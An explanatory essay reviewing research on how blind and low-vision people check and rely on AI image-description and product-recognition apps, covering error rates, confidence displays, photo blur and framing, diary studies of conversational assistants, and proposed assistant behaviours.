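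People check object labels by shaking tins, feeling packages and remembering fabrics. An app described one item as possibly an ice pop, but the participant could feel that it was three corn cobs in cellophane. Another was told that a shirt was light blue but recognized the fabric of the lavender one. These checks work because the person already knows the object, but people need the app most for things they don't know. *More Than Just Access* (2026), another interview study, also found that checking was easiest when people had background knowledge. One participant caught a measurement error because they knew the subject, not because the system had expressed doubt.

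Participants also checked with sighted people. They made a point of doing this when the stakes were high, and otherwise asked when it was convenient, for example by asking the driver who picked them up what colour their shirt was. Asking can also show that a doubted description was correct. One teacher doubted Be My AI's description of a vending machine in the staff room, but a colleague confirmed it was there.

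A second app can help, but users may not know how reliable it is either. When one participant photographed a room with TapTapSee and Seeing AI, one app labeled an object a clock and the other labeled it a hat. Another participant knew that Be My AI had listed the buttons on a grill in the wrong order, but couldn't check with Seeing AI because the buttons had symbols instead of text.

The best check in the study was a phone call. Be My AI had read out the extension number of the teacher's office phone, which the teacher wanted to give to family for emergencies. The teacher called the number first and reached the school counsellor, which showed that the number was wrong.

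### Believing a caption that makes no sense

People who notice that something doesn't fit will catch the error only if they are willing to blame the app. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) found that people often aren't. Six blind Twitter users went through 14 tweets with pictures captioned by software. Four captions were completely wrong, and the researchers had warned the participants that some would be.

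In one tweet, Hillary Clinton wrote that some people may say our best days are behind us. The picture showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption, which carried a low-confidence disclaimer, described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One woman decided the man must be old, which made the picture fit the tweet. She had told the researchers that she only half trusted captions and checked pictures with her daughter before sharing them, but she said she would probably have shared this one. The participants were skilled at making sense of things, and they used that skill to explain captions they should have rejected.

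### Telling users how sure the software is

The obvious remedy is to announce the confidence score along with the label. MacLeod and colleagues tested this online with 100 visually impaired people, who each read ten tweets. Some heard how likely the caption was to be right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat") and others how likely it was to be wrong ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong"). Half of each group heard this in words instead of numbers.

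Stressing the chance of error made people slightly more sceptical of captions that fitted the tweet badly. Their average trust in these captions was 1.8 on a three-point scale, compared with 2.0 for those who heard the chance of being right. Trust in the captions overall didn't change, and it made no difference whether the confidence was given as a number or in words.

A larger problem is that the scores can be badly wrong. A photo of an alligator crossing a golf course got the caption "a horse standing on top of a lush green field", with 98 percent confidence. In the version worded to stress the chance of error, people read that there was "no way" the caption was wrong. Of the four captions with scores above 90 percent, two contained errors, while all four with scores of 25 percent or less were wrong. The researchers picked these tweets by hand, so the proportions mean little beyond this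 set, but only the low scores were a useful guide to a caption's accuracy here.

Vision-language models have a similar problem. An app can prompt a model to state its confidence, but *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) found that small models often give much the same figure however murky the picture becomes. Of the four models that gave a figure when asked to identify something, only the largest lowered it as the picture got murkier. The models' internal probabilities still carried some information, but an app maker renting another company's model may not have access to them.

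In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) tried to get a better score by checking the model's explanation of its answer. One program turned the explanation into yes-or-no questions about the image, and a second model answered them. The share of "yes" answers measured whether the details in the explanation were in the image. Another score measured whether the explanation ruled out other plausible answers. The researchers multiplied the two scores and showed the result to online workers, who judged the model's answers without seeing the image. The workers' accuracy rose by 11.1 percentage points, and they believed wrong answers 15.4 points less often.

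This effect was much larger than that of rewording a disclaimer. But the combined score separated right from wrong answers far less well on photos taken by blind people than on an ordinary set of test images. With GPT-4o, wrong answers about blind people's photos even scored slightly higher on average than right ones. I would want that fixed, and the score tested with blind users, before putting it in an app.

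Blind people disagree about whether they want such scores. In interviews by Alharbi and colleagues, one person said they would find a human reader if they heard "80% accurate." Another objected that the software has nothing to check its output against. A third said "Either it's working or it's not working" and was too busy to care about a score.

### Saying "Don't know" more often

URCam could answer "Don't know" instead of giving a label, which gave users some protection from errors, but a quarter of the labels were still wrong. Users also had to deal with an average of 18 "Don't know" answers each. More than half the time, they responded by turning the product to show another side, which is sensible when the printing may be at the back.

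Under the threshold rule given earlier, 0.4 is right if a wrong answer is about 1.7 times as bad as no answer, assuming the scores are true probabilities. That threshold may be acceptable for crisps, but it is much too low for medicine. A higher one would also have stopped the app from choosing between two colas at 0.52 and 0.46. However, users would have had to take even more photos, and some of the rejected photos would have been good enough. *CoMet* (2026), a paper on measuring models' uncertainty, gives the example of a medicine label. A confident wrong answer could lead to a wrong dose, but needlessly declining to answer could delay access to legible instructions.

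For look-alikes, an app could instead say "Coca-Cola or Diet Coke", so the user knows what she still has to find out. However, when *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people a model's top two answers to low-confidence questions, their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model had been right but by only 5.3 points, which is not statistically significant, where it had been wrong. A second candidate doesn't help much if people can't tell which of the two is right, or if both are wrong.

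### Comparing several answers

Long descriptions need a different approach, because most of a paragraph can be right while one number is wrong. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, automated the comparison people already make by using a second app. They ran three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) three times each on the same picture. Another model split the nine descriptions into single facts, grouped the ones about the same thing, and wrote a merged description and a summary of where the models' descriptions matched and differed. For a photo of a room, the summary showed that Claude described a bed where Gemini described an armchair or a couch.

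Fifteen blind people, nine of them totally blind and six with some light perception, each worked through nine pictures. They got a single description for three pictures, a plain list of all nine descriptions for three, and the merged version for the other three. They had four minutes per picture to point out claims that seemed unreliable because they were probably false, were guesses, or were matters of opinion.

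| | One description | List of nine | Merged version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False claims correctly flagged (total) | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Guesses correctly flagged (total) | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| False alarms (total) | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

People with the merged version flagged 4.9 times as many claims as people with one description. Excluding opinions and irrelevant remarks, about 13 percent of their flags were false alarms, compared with about 22 percent for people with one description. With a single description, people mostly complained about missing details, which is little help in judging whether the rest is true, while those with several relied almost entirely on inconsistencies.

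I don't think the 4.9 means a fivefold improvement in catching errors, however. Nine descriptions contain more claims than one description does, and so more false claims to find. Chen and colleagues counted flags, not the share of errors people caught, so their result can't be compared with URCam's 0.49. They also chose difficult pictures, for which lower trust was appropriate. On easy pictures, the same display might make people doubt things that are true. One participant flagged a correct statement about Romania on a map just because some of the models' descriptions left it out.

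The method also cannot reveal an error that all the models make, and it matters a good deal whether the second answer comes from a different model. *From Seeing to Reporting* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 on finding the right place to click on a screen. Asking GPT-6.1 again exposed 17 percent of its misses, while asking a different, cheaper model exposed 61 percent but also flagged more items. The same is probably true of household photos, although reading a tin is a different task from clicking on a screen. A blind person who checks one app against another may gain little if both run on the same model.

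Disagreement between models is most useful when the user can check the detail they disagree about. One participant noticed that the models disagreed about whether a medicine bottle was square or round. He said he would know which model to distrust if he were holding the bottle.

### Do better recognisers make people careless?

As recognisers improve, users may check them less. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés. Some got recommendations from an AI system whose quality he varied at random. According to the abstract published by the Innovation Growth Lab, recruiters with the better AI judged applications less accurately than those with the worse AI, who put in more effort and time.

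Most other research points the same way. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reviews studies of people monitoring automated systems and concludes that complacency is more likely when the system is highly reliable. But in an experiment reported in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people rejected wrong advice equally often whether or not the system was usually right. Errors may also be harder to notice simply because they are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) confirmed that people who label images miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. None of these experiments tested blind people checking a camera's output.

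Even if users stop checking a more accurate recogniser altogether, the errors they miss can't exceed the errors it makes. With URCam, unnoticed errors made up 12 percent of answers. If a better recogniser is wrong 5 percent of the time, at most 5 percent of its answers can be unnoticed errors. Any recogniser with an error rate below 12 percent would therefore produce a smaller share of unnoticed errors than URCam did. The recruiters could do worse with better AI because they were able to read the résumés themselves and stopped doing it properly. A blind person with two identical cans is much less able to check the answer, so checking less carefully would do less harm.

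Errors could still do more harm if people start using the apps for riskier tasks. Many of the people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed kept to low-risk tasks because they had caught their apps making mistakes. Someone who never catches a mistake may start using the app to identify pills. In tests of *NaviNote* (2026), a system that gives blind people spoken information about places, a participant accepted a fabricated answer in one case out of 605. At that rate, a person who asks five questions a day would believe a false answer about once every four months.

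## Blurred and badly framed photos: a 2026 test on household products

How often a camera app misleads blind users depends partly on their photos. URCam mislabelled about a quarter of groceries, but it used an old network that could recognise only 15 products. Garg, Morgan and colleagues studied the vision-language models behind today's apps in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, a paper that appeared at CHI, a human-computer interaction conference, in April 2026. They surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people, then tested four models on 1,859 product photos that blind people had taken.

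### What 86 users reported

The survey ran in March 2025. Respondents lived in the United States, used a screen reader and regularly had AI describe images for them. They were practised users, and more than 80 percent had a university degree, so they are not a cross-section of blind people.

Be My AI was the most common tool for identifying products (77 percent of respondents), ahead of Seeing AI (70 percent), the captioning built into screen readers (51 percent), ChatGPT (38 percent) and Ray-Ban Meta glasses (29 percent). Only 12 percent used Lookout. Half of the respondents still used remote human helpers at least once a week.

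About two-thirds of participants would mostly use AI alone to read a food label or to identify toiletries or an unknown item at home. To find a particular product in a shop, 55 percent leaned towards human help, since a person can often guess which aisle to try. For personal matters, 56 percent preferred AI, because "If I ask a human, someone will know", but 47 percent preferred a human when they worried about where their data might end up.

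More than half of respondents leaned towards human help when safety mattered most, but 45 percent said they would mostly rely on AI to read a medicine label.

Respondents complained most often about captions that were correct but left out something important, such as "beans" without the kind of bean. They reported partly wrong captions less often, and completely invented ones least often. That ranking probably reflects what users can notice, since they can easily tell when a caption omits the flavour but not when it gives the wrong one. More than half of the respondents rarely or never checked captions with a sighted person, and some errors were discovered only by luck. One woman's app identified a bottle of lotion but got the variety wrong, and she learned that it had left a white film on her skin when somebody mentioned it. Another respondent's app identified tinned pears as peaches, to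 which her husband is severely allergic.

Two-thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good photo was the hardest part. Most needed two or three attempts per product.

### How the test worked

The photos came from VizWiz, an app that researchers introduced in 2010. A blind person photographed something and asked a question aloud, and paid workers answered it. Researchers later published 31,173 of these pictures from 11,045 users, according to Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) in *ORBIT*. Kacorri, Kitani and colleagues, in *People with Visual Impairment Training Personal Object Recognizers*, analysed 33,543 VizWiz questions and found that users often knew they were holding a can or a shirt but wanted to know its flavour, brand or colour.

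Garg and colleagues started from 23,431 VizWiz photos. Five online workers had been asked to caption each photo and note any faults. The researchers kept photos that contained text and that at least three workers had been able to caption. From these they picked photos that each showed a single product and sorted them into 729 clean photos and 1,130 in which at least four workers had reported the same fault. They confirmed what each product was themselves, sometimes by searching for the packaging online, so sighted people could identify everything in the test.

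The clean and faulty groups are extremes. Of the 14,398 photos that passed the early filters, about 44 percent had milder or more doubtful faults and were in neither group. Many of the photos were probably taken with phones whose cameras were worse than today's.

The researchers recorded each product's type, brand and variety (for example, kidney beans, Great Value, light red). They counted a caption as accurate only if it got all of these right. They accepted "soda" for "soft drink", but not "grilled chicken" for "fried chicken" or "12-pack" for a 12-ounce can. Four researchers judged all 7,436 captions without knowing which model had written each one. Their agreement on a trial batch was 0.86, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

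That test is strict about the product's name, but it doesn't cover every number in a caption. For one box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, GPT-4.1's caption listed 14 tablets and Gemini's listed 10, and the researchers marked both correct. A caption with no false statements may also be marked incorrect because it omits the product's variety.

The prompt also affects what the results mean. Garg and colleagues measured how often models named a product correctly when told to avoid vague words and not to mention blur or say that an object was only partly in view. A blind user would want to know if a photo was blurry or cut off part of the object. *VIABLE* (2026), a newer benchmark for blind people's visual assistants, counts a definite answer to a blurry picture as a failure. An app that could ask for another photo might mislead people less often.

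### What the faults cost

This is the share of products that each model named accurately:

| Photos | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 729 | 98% | 96% | 86% | 87% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78% | 79% | 50% | 52% |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 84% | 76% | 56% | 50% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89% | 87% | 71% | 35% |
| Several faults | 670 | 69% | 67% | 36% | 28% |
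| All faulty photos | 1,130 | 75% | 72% | 44% | 36% |

GPT-4.1, the best of the four models, failed on about one clean photo in 66 and one faulty photo in four. Llama and Molmo, the two that people can run on their own computers, did much worse on faulty photos. A user who runs one of them to keep her pictures private therefore gets less accurate results.

Blur did the most harm across the four models, lowering the odds of an accurate caption by 88 percent, compared with 84.5 percent for bad framing and 79.5 percent for rotation. These figures look worse than the table's because odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and they fall quickly when a system starts out nearly perfect. GPT-4.1's odds on a photo without flaws were about 61 to 1. Blur cut them by 94 percent, to 3.8 to 1, so it was still right 79 percent of the time.

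Nearly 60 percent of the faulty photos had more than one fault. The first fault usually reduced accuracy the most. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 98 percent on clean photos to 78 percent with blur, 71 percent with blur and bad framing, and 64 percent when the product was also rotated.

A round label, like those on tins and bottles, made no significant difference by itself to whether the models named the product. Survey respondents had complained about round packages, one of them because apps wouldn't read all the instructions on eye drop bottles. Brand and variety usually fit on the side facing the camera, whereas instructions run around the back.

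Large panels of text, such as nutrition tables, lowered the odds of an accurate caption by 43.5 percent. On clean photos, only Molmo did clearly worse with them (73 percent, against 87 percent for packages with neither a panel nor a round label). In one case it read "organics" on a carton of O Organics almond milk and named a different brand, Horizon Organic. When the framing was bad, a text panel seemed to help, perhaps because a long description can make up for a missing logo. Garg and colleagues also report that every model except GPT-4.1 did worse when a text panel was on a round package. For clean photos, that finding is based on nine pictures, and the other three models each got seven right.

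### How Sprite becomes Pepsi

One of the badly framed photos shows a 12-pack of Sprite Zero. The carton is blue and the word "zero" is legible, but the brand name is cut off. Gemini, Llama and Molmo identified it as Pepsi, and GPT-4.1 as Dr Pepper.

The mistake probably arises because vision-language models build answers from likely next words. The photo provides most of what the caption needs, including the cardboard box, the twelve cans, and the fact that they hold a sugar-free soft drink. The models were also asked for a brand, which the photo doesn't provide. Pepsi is a very common drink in blue packaging, so "Pepsi" is a likely next word. The researchers couldn't observe this process inside the models, but it would explain why three of them made the same mistake. A user who checked Gemini's answer against Llama's would have heard "Pepsi" twice, and the details she could check by touch,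 such as the box and the number of cans, would have been right.

The same guessing often works. GPT-4.1 and Gemini recognised a bag of Tide Pods from "Tid" and "DS". In *Shifted Reality*, Agarwal and Mowar cropped the calorie count out of a photo of a juice bottle, and GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, still gave the correct figure of 50. The figure must have come from what the model had learned about the product, but the answer implied that it came from the label. If the manufacturer had changed the recipe, the answer would have been wrong but sounded the same.

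Blur can cause worse errors. Gemini described a blurred photo of a tin of Great Value kidney beans as showing Dole strawberries in syrup, with a picture of strawberries on the label. GPT-4.1 identified the product correctly.

### Are sighted people's photos to blame?

One survey respondent thought such errors arise because models are usually "trained by non-disabled people". Developers train the models largely on pictures from the web, where sighted photographers have mostly centred the object, held the camera steady and discarded bad shots.

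The best evidence on this mismatch concerns CLIP, an older model that many other image systems have used as a component. CLIP turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, then labels each picture with the phrase whose list is most similar to the picture's. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2023) tested 25 versions of CLIP. On average, accuracy was 15 percentage points lower on blind people's pictures than on pictures from the web. The gap was 6.7 points for the best version and 22.8 for the worst.

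Part of the problem was what blind people photograph. With objects shown on their own, CLIP recognised 59 percent of everyday things but only 42 percent of things such as white canes and Braille devices. Captions in three huge training collections mentioned these objects 16 to 17 times less often than everyday ones. Training on more web pictures raised accuracy for both kinds but left the gap about the same. When the researchers gave CLIP five example pictures of each object, accuracy rose to 88 percent for everyday things and 86 percent for the others. A shortage of examples therefore explains this part of the problem well.

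Training data explains the effects of blur and bad light less well. Poor lighting lowered CLIP's accuracy by 23 points in one collection of blind people's pictures and 8 in the other, and blur lowered it by 11 and 1 points respectively. But a blurred picture also contains less information, whoever took it. Garg and colleagues only hypothesise that the four models they tested rarely saw blurred photos in training, and OpenAI and Google don't publish the training data that could show whether this is true. Molmo's developers trained it on overlapping crops of pictures, which should have prepared it for bad framing, but it still named only half of the badly framed products.

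The models seem to have had too little training in recognising familiar products from poor photos. Sighted people could identify the products, so lost information can't fully explain the errors. GPT-4.1 scored 98 percent on clean photos, so unfamiliar brands don't explain its errors either. Garg and colleagues suggest blurring, cropping and rotating good product photos and training models on the results.

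### Newer models

The four models are now old. According to the model cards that *ZoomGain* (2026) cites, Google released Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025 and Gemini 3.6 Flash in July 2026. OpenAI has moved on to GPT-6 Astra. Newer models do much better on general visual tests. In one category of *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46 percent, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 78 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 84 percent.

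It is less clear whether this holds for a blind person's blurred photo of a tin. Researchers still use VizWiz photos, but recent tests measure other things. *Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People* (Azim, Borg and colleagues, 2026) examined whether open-source models find the part of a photo that answers the user's question. *HalluPrism* (2026) used 4,319 VizWiz questions to study how to diagnose a model's failures. Neither repeats the product test on the newest commercial models.

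*Telling Is Not Seeing* (October 2026) tested how well models and sighted people could name objects from 16 categories in greyscale photos with artificial blur. Blur made every model less accurate. Seven models, including three leading ones, were affected about as much as people were, and no model tolerated more blur than people did. If the same holds for packaging, the best new models may now make out nearly as much as a sighted person could in the same photo. But reading a flavour in small type is harder than choosing among 16 kinds of object, and if a sighted person couldn't make out the product either, the user needs a better photo.

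### Help with aiming

A small correction to the framing can be enough for a model to identify a product correctly. Two photos in the test show boxes of the same Mucinex product, both blurred and lying on their side. In one, half of the "M" is outside the frame. Llama and Molmo read the name as "Aucinex", and GPT-4.1 and Gemini got the name right but missed that it was the maximum-strength version. In the other, the whole "M" is in view, and every model except Llama gave the full name and strength.

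Existing apps give some guidance, with mixed success. Of the 41 survey respondents who commented on Seeing AI's beeps, 14 were positive and 27 had mixed or negative experiences. Some found it hard to make slight adjustments with an unsteady hand. Others said the beeps led them to get a whole object into view when they only wanted one part. Be My AI can describe what is wrong with a picture, and 26 of the 47 respondents who commented on this liked it. However, it does this only after the user has taken the photo, and often leaves them to guess how to fix the problem. One respondent wrote that "you have to tell someone how to fix it", since many users have been blind since birth and have never had to think about how photos work. Only six of the 86 respondents were very confident that they knew why an app had rejected a photo.

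An app can give more specific instructions. *Understanding Personalized Accessibility through Teachable AI* (Morrison, Grayson and colleagues, 2023) describes Find My Things, a Microsoft tool for locating lost belongings. It asks the user to touch the object with the phone before filming it, so that the phone records the object's position in space. If the object leaves the picture, the phone vibrates and says something like "move left". This guidance doesn't depend on recognising the object, so an app for naming groceries could do the same.

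An app can also tell users what their photo does not show. *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People* (2025) describes a system that looks up questions blind people have asked about similar photos and uses them to decide what to describe. In one case, the user had wanted to know a product's sodium content, and the system reported that no nutrition information was visible, which would give the user a reason to turn the packet round. The system's descriptions answered the user's actual question in 70 of 92 cases.

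Even with guidance on taking photos, users still have to do the work themselves. Some respondents have other disabilities that make it hard to hold a phone steady, and one has to control their breathing to avoid blur. Garg and colleagues therefore think developers should improve the models first.

### Recognisers that users teach

Another approach is to train the software on the user's own photos, faults included. Kacorri and colleagues tried this in 2017 with eight blind people. They took a network that Google had trained on 1,000 general categories and replaced only the last layer, which turns a picture's features into a label. A handful of photos per object was enough to train the new layer. Photos from the same person tend to have the same quirks, and the recogniser has to choose only among that person's things. Accuracy varied widely between participants, exceeding 90 percent for some.

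The participants mostly picked things that feel alike, such as summer and winter versions of a body wash, or seasoned and unseasoned breadcrumbs. One chose only T-shirts.

Results were much worse in ordinary, cluttered rooms. For the ORBIT collection, 77 blind and low-vision people filmed 486 of their own belongings, alone and among other things. Massiceti and colleagues trained recognisers on each person's videos of single objects and tested them on new videos. The four methods were right in 65 to 71 percent of frames when the object was alone, but in only 50 to 54 percent when it was among other things. With one method, accuracy fell to 25 percent for some users. Starting from a stronger network helps, but clutter also reduced the accuracy of a method that used CLIP with five examples, from 88 to 69 percent for everyday objects and from 86 to 54 percent for items such as canes and Braille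 devices.

Microsoft used ORBIT to build Find My Things, which is now part of the free Seeing AI app, according to Microsoft Research. The user films an object four times, against different backgrounds and from different sides. The app picks 80 frames, turns each into a list of numbers and averages the lists into one, which serves the same purpose as a face template. This processing runs entirely on the phone and takes about three seconds on an iPhone 12 Pro. To find the object later, the user sweeps the phone around the room. The app compares parts of each camera frame with the stored average. When a match passes a high threshold, the app guides the user with beeps that get faster and higher in pitch as they approach. The app can find objects up to about four metres away.

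A wrong match here means a few extra steps, and she can feel at once that she has picked up the wrong thing. This kind of recogniser is less useful for shopping, because it can identify only items its owner has already photographed and labelled. Several people in Kacorri's study didn't know what they were photographing, and gave their pictures labels such as "another box of cereal" and "K cup, unknown flavor". Someone or something else has to identify a new tin before its owner can label it.

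## Two weeks of daily use: a diary study of a conversational assistant

After an app identifies a tin as kidney beans, the user may still need to ask for the cooking time, salt content or date. Between October and December 2024, a team at Cornell University gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app that answered such questions, and collected their photos and questions over two weeks. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) found in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* that the app's first description of a photo was nearly always free of errors. But when participants asked follow-up questions that could be answered from the photo, 22.2 percent of the replies contained something false.

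### How VisionPal worked

Commercial apps don't give researchers a way to collect usage data, so the team built its own app, VisionPal, modelled on Seeing AI. When a participant took a photo, the app sent it to OpenAI's GPT-4o with an instruction to describe it in one sentence and leave out anything obvious to a blind person. The participant could then ask questions in a chat. With each question, the app sent the photo again and the whole conversation so far. At the end, participants rated their satisfaction and trust on five-point scales.

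The participants were 19 to 75 years old, and all had used Seeing AI or Be My AI before. About two-thirds of their 551 diary entries came from homes. One man who was moving house used the app to tell his boxes apart. A Paralympic athlete checked that her guide dog was still beside the treadmill while she ran. A potter wanted to know what his clay sculptures looked like to sighted people.

Participants asked 626 follow-up questions across 375 of the entries. They tended to skip the chat when they only needed a quick overview, or when they were in public and would have had to dictate.

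### Accurate descriptions, unreliable answers

The researchers gave a first description 3 points if it contained no hallucination, 2 if it contained one, and 1 if it contained more. The average was 2.9, and 92 percent of descriptions got full marks. In the team's earlier diary study, which used an older Microsoft captioning model, the average was 1.96 and only 32 percent got full marks.

The two scores measure slightly different things. In the earlier study, 3 points meant that the description matched how a person would describe the scene. In the new one, a description could earn 3 points by mentioning very little, as long as it was true, and a single sentence leaves little room for mistakes. The improvement is still large, but probably smaller than the difference in scores.

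Of the 626 follow-up questions, the researchers judged that the photo contained the answer to 549. VisionPal responded to those as follows:

| Response | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 57% |
| True but incomplete | 35 | 6% |
| Partly false | 43 | 8% |
| Entirely false | 79 | 14% |
| Abstention | 59 | 11% |
| Question ignored or technical failure | 22 | 4% |

The two kinds of false answer total 122, which gives the 22.2 percent. But participants could be misled only when they got an answer. They got 468 answers, and 26 percent of those contained something false.

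Questions about text and graphics were the most common and had the worst results. Of 156 such questions, 54 (34.6 percent) got a false or partly false answer, and VisionPal declined to answer another 28. Of the 118 it did answer, 46 percent got an answer with an error. It did much better on visible features such as colour, where 77 percent of answers were correct, and on requests to confirm something (68 percent).

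These figures exclude 77 questions that no one could answer from the photo, for example because it was too blurred. The app should have declined to answer all of them, but the researchers noticed that it gave confident-sounding answers even when text was unreadable. The share of all 626 questions that got a false answer is therefore between 19 percent, if the app never made up an answer to those 77, and 32 percent, if it always did.

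### Why a wrong dose is hard to notice

VisionPal gave participants wrong addresses and cooking times, and confused medicine doses such as 100 mg and 200 mg. One participant had trouble boarding a plane because the app misread a seat number. Another asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mould on it. The app replied that none was visible, but a friend nearby could see it.

Some errors are easier to catch. SmarterArticles' *When Help Makes Things Up* (2026) quotes a case from an American Foundation for the Blind survey, in which someone asked an AI tool how to use a medicine and was told to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The medicine was in a tube and meant for the skin, so the user knew at once that something was wrong.

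If an app misreads a dose as 200 mg, the answer contains no clue to the error. A misread letter often produces a non-word or a word that doesn't fit the sentence, but a misread digit always produces another number, which may be plausible because many medicines come in several strengths. The barcode on the packet has a check digit to catch this kind of error, but the printed dose doesn't. The rest of the answer, including the medicine's name, may be right. Non-visual checking doesn't help much either, because tablets of different strengths can feel the same, and people usually ask about a dose because they don't remember it.

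Participants still liked the app. They rated their satisfaction at 4.13 out of 5 on average and their trust at 3.76. In the earlier study, satisfaction had averaged 2.76 out of 5 and trust 2.43 on a four-point scale. Only 26 of the 446 rated entries had one of the two lowest trust scores. These typically came from people who had discovered an error straight away, by acting on the answer or asking someone sighted, since people who believed a wrong answer, such as an incorrect dose, had no reason to give a low score.

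One participant gradually stopped cross-checking as the app kept getting things right. This is reasonable for descriptions but risky for medicine labels, because an app that describes things reliably can still be unreliable at reading labels.

### Why follow-up answers were worse

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues think training is partly to blame. Companies adjust their models using people's judgements of which answers are better, and people tend to dislike "I am unsure". Training may therefore favour plausible answers over expressions of doubt. This would explain the confident readings of illegible text, but the researchers didn't test it. They also cite research in which models became less reliable as conversations got longer, but that can't explain much here because the average conversation had fewer than two questions.

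Another, simpler explanation is that a model can describe a photo in one sentence by mentioning only what is large and obvious. A question forces it to deal with a particular detail, often small print that the user didn't know was there when she aimed the camera. The model might have made just as many mistakes in its descriptions if it had been told to include every number on the packet.

### Would a newer model do better?

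A current assistant would probably do better, although it is hard to say by how much. The study used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, which is several generations old. The researchers also did not instruct it on how to answer questions, which the maker of a commercial app could do. GPT-4.1, released the following year, named 98 percent of the products in Garg and colleagues' clean photos, but reading a dose is harder than naming a product.

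Published results for 2026 models on this kind of task are scarce. *AI agents promise digital independence, but what does the research actually show?* (A11y explained, 2026) describes a diary study from September in which eight blind people used GPT-5 for three weeks. It carried out 52.5 percent of the commands that the researchers evaluated. Those commands were for operating a computer, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the model reads labels through a camera.

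The participants in the Cornell study weren't typical either, since they were all experienced users. Beginners might ask less useful questions or believe more of the answers. The participants knew researchers would see their entries, so they may have left out some private matters, and the researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on the app alone. Six of the 20 participants asked half the questions, so the error rates depend heavily on what those six asked.

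### What the researchers want from an assistant

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues argue that developers should work on more than accuracy. They list nine behaviours that together make up what they call the "visual assistant" skill:

| Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|
| Neutral language | Call it a slice of pepperoni pizza, and leave out "delicious-looking" |
| Agreeing on a style | Ask whether the user generally prefers one sentence or several |
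| Starting from the goal | When a kitchen is in view, ask what she wants to do there |
| Help with the photo | Tell her to turn the can slowly until she hears a sound |
| Best effort, with a caveat | Say that it looks like chocolate cake, but that she should check the label for nuts |
| Adapting to the situation | Switch to hands-free listening while she is eating |
| Privacy warnings | Tell her that an address is in view and how to keep it out of the picture |
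| Admitting uncertainty | Say that the fruit is probably ripe, and suggest feeling and smelling it |
| Handing over | Refer her to a specialist or a manual when the assistant doesn't know |

Several of these come from participants' complaints. The athlete called phrases such as "warm setting" manipulative because she didn't want an app to tell her how to feel. Another participant wanted the app to say "I can't be too sure" before guessing.

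The behaviours are proposals, and the study didn't test whether they reduce errors. Admitting uncertainty is most likely to help with misread numbers, but it requires a model whose confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. Some models don't meet that requirement, such as the captioning software that labelled an alligator a horse with high confidence. The suggestion to feel and smell the fruit is useful even when the model's confidence is wrong, because the user can check for herself. For a dose, the assistant could similarly suggest taking a second photo or asking a sighted helper.

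Be My AI already had an instruction of this kind. *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models* reports the assistant's standing instructions, obtained by asking it for them in various ways. The assistant was supposed to transcribe text word for word if the user asked, and to suggest the "Call a volunteer" button whenever it wasn't sure of its answer. The second instruction can't prevent an error that the model is confident about.

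### Be My AI gives long answers to short questions

*Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is the University of Maryland study of Be My AI that Mirchandani reported in October 2026. The researchers worked with 11 blind people, four of them totally blind. In a lab session, they taught the participants several ways to steer the assistant, such as asking for less detail or explaining their goal. The participants then used it in daily life for ten days. The researchers collected 418 interactions from the lab session and the diaries combined.

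In the median diary interaction, the participant entered 10 words and Be My AI returned 160. A response of that length takes about a minute to hear at an ordinary speaking pace, though many blind people set their screen readers much faster.

Much of the excess came about because Be My AI didn't let users send a question with the first photo, so every conversation began with a general description. Six of the 11 participants considered this a critical limitation. One had tried to find her keys in an unfamiliar room and got "a bunch of information that I did not want". Another, who was looking for her TV remote, would have preferred to hear only that it wasn't in the picture, so that she could quickly take another photo.

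VisionPal had the opposite problem. It began with a single sentence, and the athlete said getting the rest was "like pulling teeth". Both apps wrote the first description before the user could say what they wanted to know. Letting people ask a question first seems like an easy improvement, though it may not be enough. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) found that Be My AI struggled to work out users' intentions from their first queries.

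Be My AI's long descriptions did have one advantage, in that they usually identified things before users could ask. Only 9 percent of the diary interactions included a question about what something was, compared with 44 percent of questions in a sample from VizWiz.

Participants found ways around the verbosity. One repeatedly told Be My AI to describe a single thing "and nothing else around it". Another explained that she was blind and couldn't see how the photo was framed. After that, it described where things were in relation to nearby objects, instead of placing them at the top left of the image. But Be My AI didn't save preferences between chats, so users had to repeat such instructions.

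Participants regarded more than 80 percent of their diary interactions as successful. This is compatible with the Cornell study, in which 57 percent of answers were correct, because users count a wrong answer as a success if they believe it. A few participants accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs, which they had no easy way to check. One woman caught an error when Be My AI said a bag of salad had expired in February 2024, because she knew it couldn't be that old.

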